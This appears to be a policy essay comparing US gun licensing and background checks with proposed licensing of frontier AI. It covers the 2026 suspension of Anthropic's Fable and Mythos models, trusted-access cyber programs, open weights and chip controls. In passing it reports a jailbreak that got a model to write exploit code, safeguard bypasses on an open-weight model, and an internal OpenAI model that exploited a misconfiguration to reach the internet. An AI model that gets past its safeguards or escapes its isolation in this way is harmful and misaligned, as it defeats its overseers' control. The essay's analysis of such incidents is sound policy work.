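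Other proposals would require a model to spend three to nine months in public use before its developer could use it for research. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that this would help, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. Lorica, a technology commentator generally wary of new regulation, considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

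The Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist. The accord doesn't require a license, so the government would have none to revoke if a company broke its commitments.

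Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. One of the assessment's tests requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. Many of these questions concern politically forbidden or discriminatory content, so the test does little to measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to notify regulators, assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require a license.

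### How Anthropic's Fable model went offline

The events that have brought the United States closest to licensing an AI model began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it, to defend computer systems. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

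Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government used an export control, which can require a company to get a license before supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

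The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

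Trump administration officials said Anthropic's "recklessness" triggered export controls on its latest AI models (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denies this and says the reported technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

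Neither account is conclusive. Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The outcome fits a narrow flaw somewhat better than a total failure of the safeguards, because Anthropic's main technical fix was a better classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) aimed at the reported technique. But officials may have had other reasons to back down. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) notes that several outlets pointed to industry criticism and fears that foreign rivals would gain ground. The claim that officials feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos comes from anonymous sources.

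The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it sent a letter allowing a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable. Officials lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was back the next day, 19 days after the order. The Next Web reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and repair security flaws, tell officials about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

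Lutnick's wording suggests a license, but Fable had no published test to pass. Anthropic also had to comply at once, while a gun maker facing the loss of its license can demand a hearing and then go to court. If the gun maker asks, ATF must postpone the revocation while the hearing is pending. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

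Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic has since promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. This vetting depends on the company's promise.

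### One company, two licenses

Suppose a company called Larch wants to make pistols in one building and train a frontier model in another. The gun column below follows federal law. The AI column combines features of the proposals above, since no license for AI developers exists.

| Step | Larch makes pistols | Larch trains a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| When it needs permission | Before it starts making guns for sale | Before a training run above a set amount of compute, and again before release |
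| What it submits | A form, $150 for three years, and the fingerprints and photographs of the people who control the company | A training plan, a risk assessment, and a plan to keep thieves from stealing the weights |
| How officials decide | ATF checks those people and the premises. It must issue the license if Larch meets the conditions in the law. | Examiners judge whether the plan is safe enough. |
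| What it does during production | It puts a serial number on each pistol and records it within seven days. | It keeps the model isolated and reports anything the model does without permission. |
| What happens before a sale or release | Federal law requires no safety test of the pistol. | Testers look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the safeguards. |
| What happens if something goes wrong | ATF can revoke the license for a willful violation of the law. | The regulator reassesses the model and can order Larch to fix or withdraw it. |

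An ATF inspector can check almost every requirement of a gun license by looking at documents, for example to see whether a serial number has been recorded. Some states also require tests of the gun itself. California requires a laboratory to fire 600 rounds from a new handgun design and drop the gun onto concrete to see whether it goes off. These tests show whether the gun works reliably, but not whether its buyer will shoot someone, and a laboratory can define failure in advance.

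In the first step of Larch's AI application, examiners have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so even a careful training plan may produce a dangerous model. Examiners can check more during training. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI responded by adding layers of isolation and cutting off live internet access. An inspector could verify that Larch had taken the same precautions.

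The tests before release are harder to interpret. If testers get Larch's model to explain how to make a weapon, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, they may just not have found the right prompt. Before Fable's release, Anthropic, the US and UK governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. The dispute between the company and the government three days after the release was about how much a narrower jailbreak mattered.

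A numerical pass mark would still require judgment. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. If Larch's safeguard had a 99% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attacker would gain, how quickly Larch would notice the attempts, and how much legitimate work a stricter filter would block.

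The gun license and the AI license also differ after release. The nearest gun equivalent of a jailbreak is a "switch", a small part that makes a pistol fire automatically. A gun maker doesn't lose its federal license because customers illegally fit switches to its pistols. But an AI regulator could hold Larch responsible for foreseeing how people will tamper with its model, if Larch still hosts the model and can change it.

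### Objections and replies

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's outline "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford long tests and staff to deal with officials, while a small rival may be unable to. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay from Stanford University, that even potentially useful rules could give powerful AI companies an advantage. Established companies have also helped shape the proposals. The contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

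The gun license shows that licensing doesn't have to keep newcomers out, since tens of thousands of gun businesses hold one. But it is cheap and involves no product testing. Supporters of AI licensing usually reply that their license would apply only to frontier models, which few companies can afford to train anyway.

This reply is good when the law takes effect, but it gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper and training methods improve. A fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies and universities. If the threshold rises with the frontier, companies will be able to train models without a license that would have needed one a few years earlier, even though those models are just as dangerous as before. Raising the threshold makes sense only if defenses have improved in the meantime, for example because software companies have used stronger models to fix the flaws that weaker ones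 can exploit.

A regulator also needs people who understand the models. Guha and colleagues wrote that no US agency was well placed or funded to audit AI, and Lorica expects governments to struggle to hire enough experts. There has been some progress. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But if the center tested such strong safeguards and the government still restricted the model, the government lacked more than expertise. Anthropic has also promised staff and computing power for government testing, which would help the testers but make them more dependent on a company they are supposed to judge.

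Private auditors are another option, and the White House accord relies on them. Lorica cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities received top grades. An auditor that an AI company chooses and pays would have the same incentive to be lenient. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. A government could also assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund, so that auditors wouldn't lose clients by writing harsh reports.

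Independent auditors would still need a standard to audit against. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could find the technique.

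If regulators use the first criterion to approve whole models, each new model could pass by being only slightly more dangerous than those already available, while the total danger kept growing. A regulator would need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with models already on the market. The scoring also doesn't specify the score at which a model should go offline. Setting that threshold is a political decision about how much risk to accept.

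Supporters of licensing can reply that a license doesn't have to wait for a perfect test of safety. Lorica finds security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals, and also supports requiring companies to monitor their AI agents and report serious incidents. An inspector could check all of these. A first AI license could therefore look more like the gun maker's. It could require secure premises, honest records and prompt reports, and add tests of the model as those tests improve. This would be easier to enforce than the licenses people have proposed, but a company could meet every condition and still release a dangerous model.

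Guha and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether licensing models would address the harm people fear. Their main example was biological weapons. In a widely reported MIT study, students used chatbots for an hour to see whether the models could help non-scientists cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They suggested controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more good than controls on models. They also recalled a similar panic in 2010 over synthetic biology, which didn't lead to the predicted disasters.

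That comparison with Wikipedia is several years old, and models have improved enormously since. It would be much harder to claim that Mythos 5 only repeats what is in a library. But the question is still a good one, as the order against Fable shows. The reported danger was that someone could misuse the model, but the order restricted access by nationality. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep access while cutting off a Canadian hospital trying to secure its computers, though in practice both lost access.

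The episode also illustrates the essay's point that regulators can't have everything they want at once. Anthropic's improved classifier blocks harmless programming requests more often. To investigate jailbreaks, the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which gives them somewhat less privacy. A license that required the strongest possible safeguards would in effect make these trade-offs for everyone. One that required approval before publishing a model could also face a free-speech challenge.

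Guha and colleagues would start with better information. They recommend that companies report harmful incidents and that the government explore ways to oversee outside audits, and they advise against creating a single super-agency for AI. Starting with information is probably better for common harms such as fraud, because regulators can learn from early cases and write rules that fit. It works less well for the harms that make people want a license, such as a pandemic, because an incident report would come too late to prevent the first one.

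## Who in AI could be background-checked?

A gun dealer's background check depends on two things that AI mostly lacks. Congress has specified who may not have a gun, so the FBI only has to check whether the buyer is prohibited, not predict what the buyer will do. The dealer can also refuse at a single moment, the sale. No US law specifies who may not use a powerful AI model, and access to a hosted model can continue for years.

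A deployer can partly make up for the missing list by continuing to monitor its customers and cutting them off if necessary, unless they have downloaded the model. How useful a check would be also depends on whether it covers a developer's own staff, customers who rent large amounts of compute, customers who want a model with fewer safeguards, or everybody.

### Staff at AI developers

An employee might be able to copy a model's weights or tamper with its training without facing any of the safeguards that apply to the public. Biology laboratories have a similar problem, and US law already requires checks there. The Federal Select Agent Program covers organizations that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Model Registries* that these organizations must register and disclose who has access, and that key individuals undergo background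 checks. The program's legal list of barred people looks a lot like the gun list and includes fugitives, unlawful drug users and people convicted of serious crimes.

No comparable federal program covers AI developers. McKernon and colleagues want a national registry of frontier models, which would collect information about the models and their developers but would not vet staff. Developers can check applicants' criminal records and past jobs, as other employers do, and people who work on classified projects need a security clearance. The June 2026 export order, which also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, came closest to a legal bar.

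Congress could extend the laboratory rules to staff who can access a frontier model's weights, a small group already known to their employer. But a clean record is weak evidence that an insider can be trusted. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working for firms in China. Google had hired him in 2019, about three years before the alleged copying began, so a check at hiring would have found no sign of it. Limits on copying files, and logs of who opens them, would probably do more against this kind of theft.

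### Customers who rent compute

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already have similar duties. As the law firm Blank Rome describes it, the rule would require providers to have a written program for identifying customers, much like a bank's, and to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. It would also let the department restrict access for certain foreigners or countries.

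The rule targets foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The provider could then check its customers against government lists of people and companies under sanctions or export restrictions. Officials compile those lists for foreign policy and national security reasons, so an ordinary American criminal would probably not appear on them.

The proposal has made little progress. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final version as pending, though VOVE ID sells identity checks and so has an interest in the subject. The rule also lost some of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI. According to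 Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule would carry out parts of that order and a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks.

Customer checks have advanced further for the chips themselves. VOVE ID reports that by January 2026 the bureau had made these checks one of its licensing conditions for exporting advanced AI chips.

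Customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model should be the easiest group outside the developers to check. There are few of them, they spend enormous sums, and the provider has to bill them. A customer could still use a shell company or split the work among several providers, and the largest developers can avoid the check by building their own data centers. Someone who only wants to *run* a dangerous model needs far less compute than training it took, and would look like thousands of other customers.

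### Customers who want fewer safeguards

Most existing checks are voluntary. AI companies run them because a security engineer testing a repair and a criminal planning a break-in may type the same request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to users with different levels of access. When a user asks for working code that exploits a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, while the same model with access for verified defenders writes the code. If the user then asks it to try the code on a live website, the model declines and offers safer help. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, builds a tool for attacking live targets and proves that it works by breaking into a test system. OpenAI intended this version to be more willing to help with such requests but did not intend it to be much more capable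 than the ordinary one. A customer who passes the check therefore gets fewer refusals, but not necessarily a stronger model.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to invited partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company later invited another 150 organizations, including power, water and healthcare providers, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

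An invitation list leaves out everyone the company hasn't thought of. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a program that takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, or an organization's registration details as well; a description of the security work |
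| Red Team Access, for authorized attacks on a company's systems | Organizations only, with up to 75 users | Evidence of genuine security work; a statement that the organization has certain protections in place, including background checks |
| Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids | Organizations only, with up to 25 users | All those protections and more; proof of authority to test such systems; a review in which the US government takes part |

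Little of this is a background check in the gun-law sense. At the lowest tier, Anthropic establishes who the applicant is and what they say they do, but the requirements don't include a criminal records search. At the higher tiers, the customer vouches for its own background checks, as if a gun dealer sold to a security firm on the firm's word that it had vetted its guards.

OpenAI has emphasized wide access more. In February 2026 it introduced automated identity checks for individual defenders, and in April it announced that it was expanding access to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide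 who gets to defend themselves".

Ten weeks later, the government did something close to that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. The company objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, as ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers*. But OpenAI also restricts access voluntarily. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that in September it reserved the full cyber abilities of its Astra model for a limited group of testers.

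Biology programs work similarly, though the applicant's institution matters more. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must appoint someone to watch for insider threats, run background checks "where appropriate", and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic has blocked professional biology and drug-development questions on its Fable models because the answers could also help someone cause harm. By November it was inviting biomedical researchers to apply for Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

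### Ordinary users

Most people who use a chatbot have never shown it an identity document, but that may be starting to change. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users of its consumer plans for government ID and biometric data, such as a face scan. Techzine noted that the policy doesn't specify exactly when Anthropic will ask for them. Once a user's identity is verified, a background check also requires someone to decide which records count against that user.

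A user licence would add training. The AI driver's licence proposed online, mentioned earlier, would require people to study for perhaps 5 to 12 hours, pass an online test and show valid ID. An international body would set the requirements, independent organizations would issue the licences, and deployers would have to turn away anyone without one. Switzerland's gun permit, one of the proposal's models, also requires a clean criminal record and no sign that the applicant is a threat.

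A course might prevent careless mistakes, but a person planning an attack can pass a test. The proposal also expects the cheapest and most convenient licences to be the most successful, which would reward issuers for making the test easy. Its scope is also odd, because it would cover systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, a category based largely on a system's purpose. A recruiter using software to sort job applications might need a licence, while someone asking a general chatbot about viruses might not.

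Even a much better check would work poorly on so many people. To use invented numbers, suppose a company has a billion users and 1 in 100,000 of them intends serious harm. Its check catches 90% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that 10,000 people apply for restricted access to a more dangerous model, and that 1 in 100 of them is dangerous, because such a model attracts people who want to misuse it.

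| | All users | Applicants for restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Dangerous people among them | 10,000 | 100 |
| Dangerous people the check finds | 9,000 | 90 |
| Dangerous people the check misses | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless people it flags | about 10 million | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged person is dangerous | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 2 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. It does badly on the whole population because dangerous people are so rare there that even a small error rate among the harmless produces far more false alarms than correct flags. To make a flag as informative as it is for the applicants, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

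The company could investigate everyone the check flags. If each case took an hour, one reviewer could get through the flagged applicants in about five weeks, but the flagged users would take 5,000 reviewers a year. An hour also might not be enough to find out what a stranger intends to do.

A gun check avoids some of this problem because it doesn't try to measure danger. A person with a felony conviction fails whether or not they would ever hurt anyone, and lawmakers have accepted that. The check can still go wrong if a record is missing or belongs to somebody with a similar name. For an AI list modeled on the gun list, lawmakers would also have to decide which classes of people to bar, and that choice would be harder. A hacking conviction seems relevant, but many skilled hackers have never been convicted, or live abroad, where US records wouldn't show a conviction. The government has tried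 once to bar a class of people from a frontier model, and that class, all foreign nationals, included most of the world's population.

The example supports checks on restricted access, on two conditions. The company has to keep monitoring users after it approves them, because the ten dangerous applicants whom the check misses get the more dangerous model. The ordinary model's safeguards also have to hold, because nearly all of the 10,000 dangerous users never apply for restricted access.

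### Checking the request before the person

A company can also choose whom to check based on users' behavior. To continue the invented example, suppose an automatic filter for weapons questions stops 80% of the dangerous users and one harmless user in 1,000, and the company runs background checks only on the users the filter stops. It finds 7,200 dangerous people instead of 9,000, but wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones instead of 10 million.

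Real results would be worse if the two tests often made the same mistakes. A vaccine researcher asks the questions that trip the filter, and might also be flagged by a background check that counts unusual laboratory purchases. Still, the filter lets a company operate without checking most people's backgrounds.

DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, work on this principle. US government guidance, first issued in 2010, recommends that they compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous germs and toxins and screen their customers. If an order matches, the company looks more closely at the customer's institution and reasons for ordering. An AI deployer can see more, because it can follow a whole conversation, and it can stop partway through. But harmful requests are harder for it to recognize, because a user can ask for the same help in many ways, whereas a DNA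 company checks orders against a fairly definite set of sequences.

People can evade even a definite list. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that they had used simple tricks to disguise orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and that 36 of 38 companies sent the pieces. Chatbot users can similarly split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and using several accounts or several companies' models makes the project harder to spot.

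### Privacy, exclusion and false identities

The FBI has to destroy an approved gun buyer's details within a day, while AI companies want to keep records for longer to spot misuse. Anthropic requires most participants in its cyber program to let it retain their data, and OpenAI has warned that its more permissive models may come with limits for customers whose use it can't see. These records can be more revealing than a gun purchase, since people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Attaching a passport to the account makes a leak worse and makes it easier for the company to pass a name to the police, whether or not the law requires it to.

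Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that identity checks may make Claude harder to use and that users may switch to other services in response. A strict check on ordinary users could therefore leave a company knowing less about the people it most wants to watch, if they are among those who leave.

Checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Under Anthropic's rules, a self-taught researcher working alone can't get beyond Defense Access, however skilled. A small testing firm without recognized credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a new firm has to wait. Both can still do a lot of defensive work at the lower tier. But large, established companies can produce the paperwork more easily, and attackers can act while defenders wait for approval.

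Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. But a gun buyer who fails a check has stronger rights. They can ask the FBI for the reason and challenge a mistaken record, whereas Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If governments come to rely on these programs, they will need to let people appeal to someone other than the company.

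People who can't pass a check may borrow the identity of someone who can, as happens when a straw buyer purchases a gun for someone else. Some of the AI programs' rules are meant to prevent this. Anthropic limits the number of users at the higher tiers and turns off special access in an organization's workspaces if the organization exceeds the limit. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and so far it can't let those clients type their own requests. Both companies also require stronger protection against stolen passwords, since a thief who takes over an approved account gets its privileges without applying.

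These rules don't help much if the approved person passes on the answers. If an account is stolen, a deployer might notice that a hospital's security team has started probing a bank, but it is less likely to notice anything if the account belongs to a firm that banks hire to test their security. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for another of its cyber programs, states that its identity and work checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that OpenAI also relies on the model's other safeguards.

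## Can AI models be controlled once they can be copied?

Checks on customers work only while the company controls access to the model. A person who runs a downloaded copy never opens an account or shows an ID, and the developer can't see what they ask it. Many critics of AI regulation think the comparison with guns fails for this reason.

Arming a million people requires making a million guns. A frontier AI model is very expensive to train, but each additional copy needs only enough disk space to hold it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Legal terms do little to make up for this. Meta's license for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

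Copying also means that a rule could fail almost completely even if nearly every company obeys it. If one frontier developer anywhere in the world publishes its model's weights, or one thief posts them, everybody who wants the model can have it. With guns, if one dealer in a thousand is dishonest, criminals have to find that dealer, and each sale adds only one gun.

### Do controls only buy time?

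*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, dates from when GPT-4 was among the best models. It argues that licensing would "at most, buy a few years" and points out that malicious developers can ignore the law. Governments could watch data centers for customers who use a lot of compute, but would have to watch smaller and smaller customers because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the best open models, needed fewer than 400 chips for two months, which the essay priced at under $1 million.

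Training a leading model from scratch has since become more expensive, so few groups can do it. This has helped licensing less than one might expect, because some of those groups give their models away.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) predicts that unlicensed "pirate AI" would spread as pirate radio did, using free models that are weaker than the licensed ones but good enough. Tom Wheeler, who wrote it, once ran the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio stations and hunts for unlicensed ones, including one run from a laptop and transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Unlicensed models are, if anything, harder to find than pirate stations, because a station has to broadcast a signal that inspectors can trace, while a model on a private server gives off nothing similar. Wheeler would regulate the results of using AI instead, since fraud is illegal whichever model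 the fraudster uses.

Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* responds to ControlAI's plan for licenses and bans by comparing AI directly with guns. It accepts that controls on large data centers might work for a while, because such centers are about as hard to hide as a big illegal gun factory. But it argues that 3D-printed guns have already shown that targeting big producers can't contain a technology forever, and that people will one day be able to do advanced AI research in "mom's basement". It instead favors keeping AI away from power plants, weapons and dangerous chemicals, and preparing for misuse.

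So even these critics expect controls to cause some delay. They disagree with supporters of licensing about how long the delay would last and whether it would justify the drawbacks of the controls.

### Gun files and gun kits

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, because putting them online might count as exporting weapons data. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on other sites.

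Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015, and in 2018 the government settled and agreed to let it publish the files. A group of states then persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block publication. In 2021 the Commerce Department took over, with a rule that required a license to post ready-to-print files for a gun's frame or receiver. Defense Distributed also argued that the files were protected speech, a defense that, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), would not rule out regulating AI models. The litigation was about what one organization could put on its own website, and a determined person could get the files elsewhere throughout.

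Someone with a design file still has to make a gun that works. When ATF tested the Liberator, a 3D-printed pistol, a copy made from one plastic blew apart on the first shot, while a copy made from a tougher plastic fired eight shots. Designs have improved since, and many printed guns now combine a printed frame with an ordinary metal barrel and slide. US federal law treats the frame as the gun and lets people buy the barrel without a background check. The European Union also controls barrels, slides and bolts, which are harder to make at home. The American approach looks worse as printers improve, because it controls the part that hobbyists can most easily print.

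Gun kits were easier to regulate. Companies sold nearly finished frames, often with all the other parts, without background checks or the serial numbers used to trace guns. Police asked federal authorities to trace about 1,600 of these guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF's 2022 rule treated many of the kits as guns. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2, rejecting a claim that the Gun Control Act never allowed it. The Act covers weapons that a person can "readily" convert to fire, and someone who had never seen one popular kit built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court left open whether the Act reaches parts that need much more work. The later Texas ruling against the rule rests on constitutional grounds.

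The kits were a reasonable target partly because a company had to manufacture and ship every one, so officials knew whom to regulate. The law also judged a kit by what a buyer could quickly turn it into. Regulators could judge open-weight models the same way, by testing them after someone has tried to remove the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in which simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The testers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US and British governments have also tested Z.ai's models.

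The comparison is limited because every buyer of a gun kit has to spend the 21 minutes assembling the gun, but once one person has removed a model's refusals and posted the modified model, others can use it without repeating that work.

### Counting chips

Supporters of control reply that AI depends on hardware nobody can make at home. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few factories and run in data centers with noticeably large electricity bills. The chips can also be counted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Even From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, which opposes licensing, considers limits on hardware by far the most feasible kind, partly because officials can apply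 the same numerical limit to every company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a system of chip controls called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends it, describes how it would work:

1. Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
2. Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
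3. Data centers register, and inspectors check that they are secure against hackers.
4. A data center that trains models publishes basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and must be able to prove that it is running the code it claims to run.
5. Eventually, software on the chips lets either the United States or China stop their work.

Counting the chips in a data center lets inspectors calculate the most computation it can have done, which is the number of chips times the speed of each times how long they ran. If the declared jobs add up to far less than that, inspectors can ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Unlike US gun records, the register would also track each chip through resale.

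Developers would struggle to get around such a system by using ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest training run across scattered machines has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and Plan A estimates that training a frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Parts of a system for controlling chips already exist. In January 2026, the US government began requiring makers of certain exported chips to have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance.

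Falling costs would gradually wear this control down, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned. Chips become about 30% cheaper each year for the same computing power, according to Astral Codex Ten. The 44-fold saving on image classifiers came from better methods rather than cheaper chips, and works out to about 42% less computation each year. If both trends applied to today's models, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall by 59% a year:

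| Cost to train the model today | After three years | After five years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $7 million | $1.1 million | about 5 |
| $1 billion | $68 million | $11 million | about 8 |

Language models may not follow the same path as image classifiers, so these dates are only a rough guide. A rule with a fixed compute threshold would fail earlier. After five years of such progress, a developer could match today's model with about a fifteenth of the computation, and long before then could match a model just over the threshold while staying under it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspect more companies each time.

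Chip controls also do little about models that are already public. Running one takes far less computing power than training it, though more than most people own. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 19 H100s, a common AI chip that costs around $40,000 apiece. But users can rent the hardware. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long attempt by the open-weight GLM-5.2 to break into a simulated company network cost about $46.

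Limiting open-weight models also requires both the United States and China. A US law could stop American companies from publishing these models, but Americans could still download Chinese ones. Most open-weight models are Chinese, even though China's small share of the world's chips has slowed its developers. The White House has also accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of using banned Nvidia chips. Plan A would have both countries stop big companies from training new open-weight models after 2030.

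### How far behind are the open models?

A government's restriction on the best hosted model matters only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January at four months.

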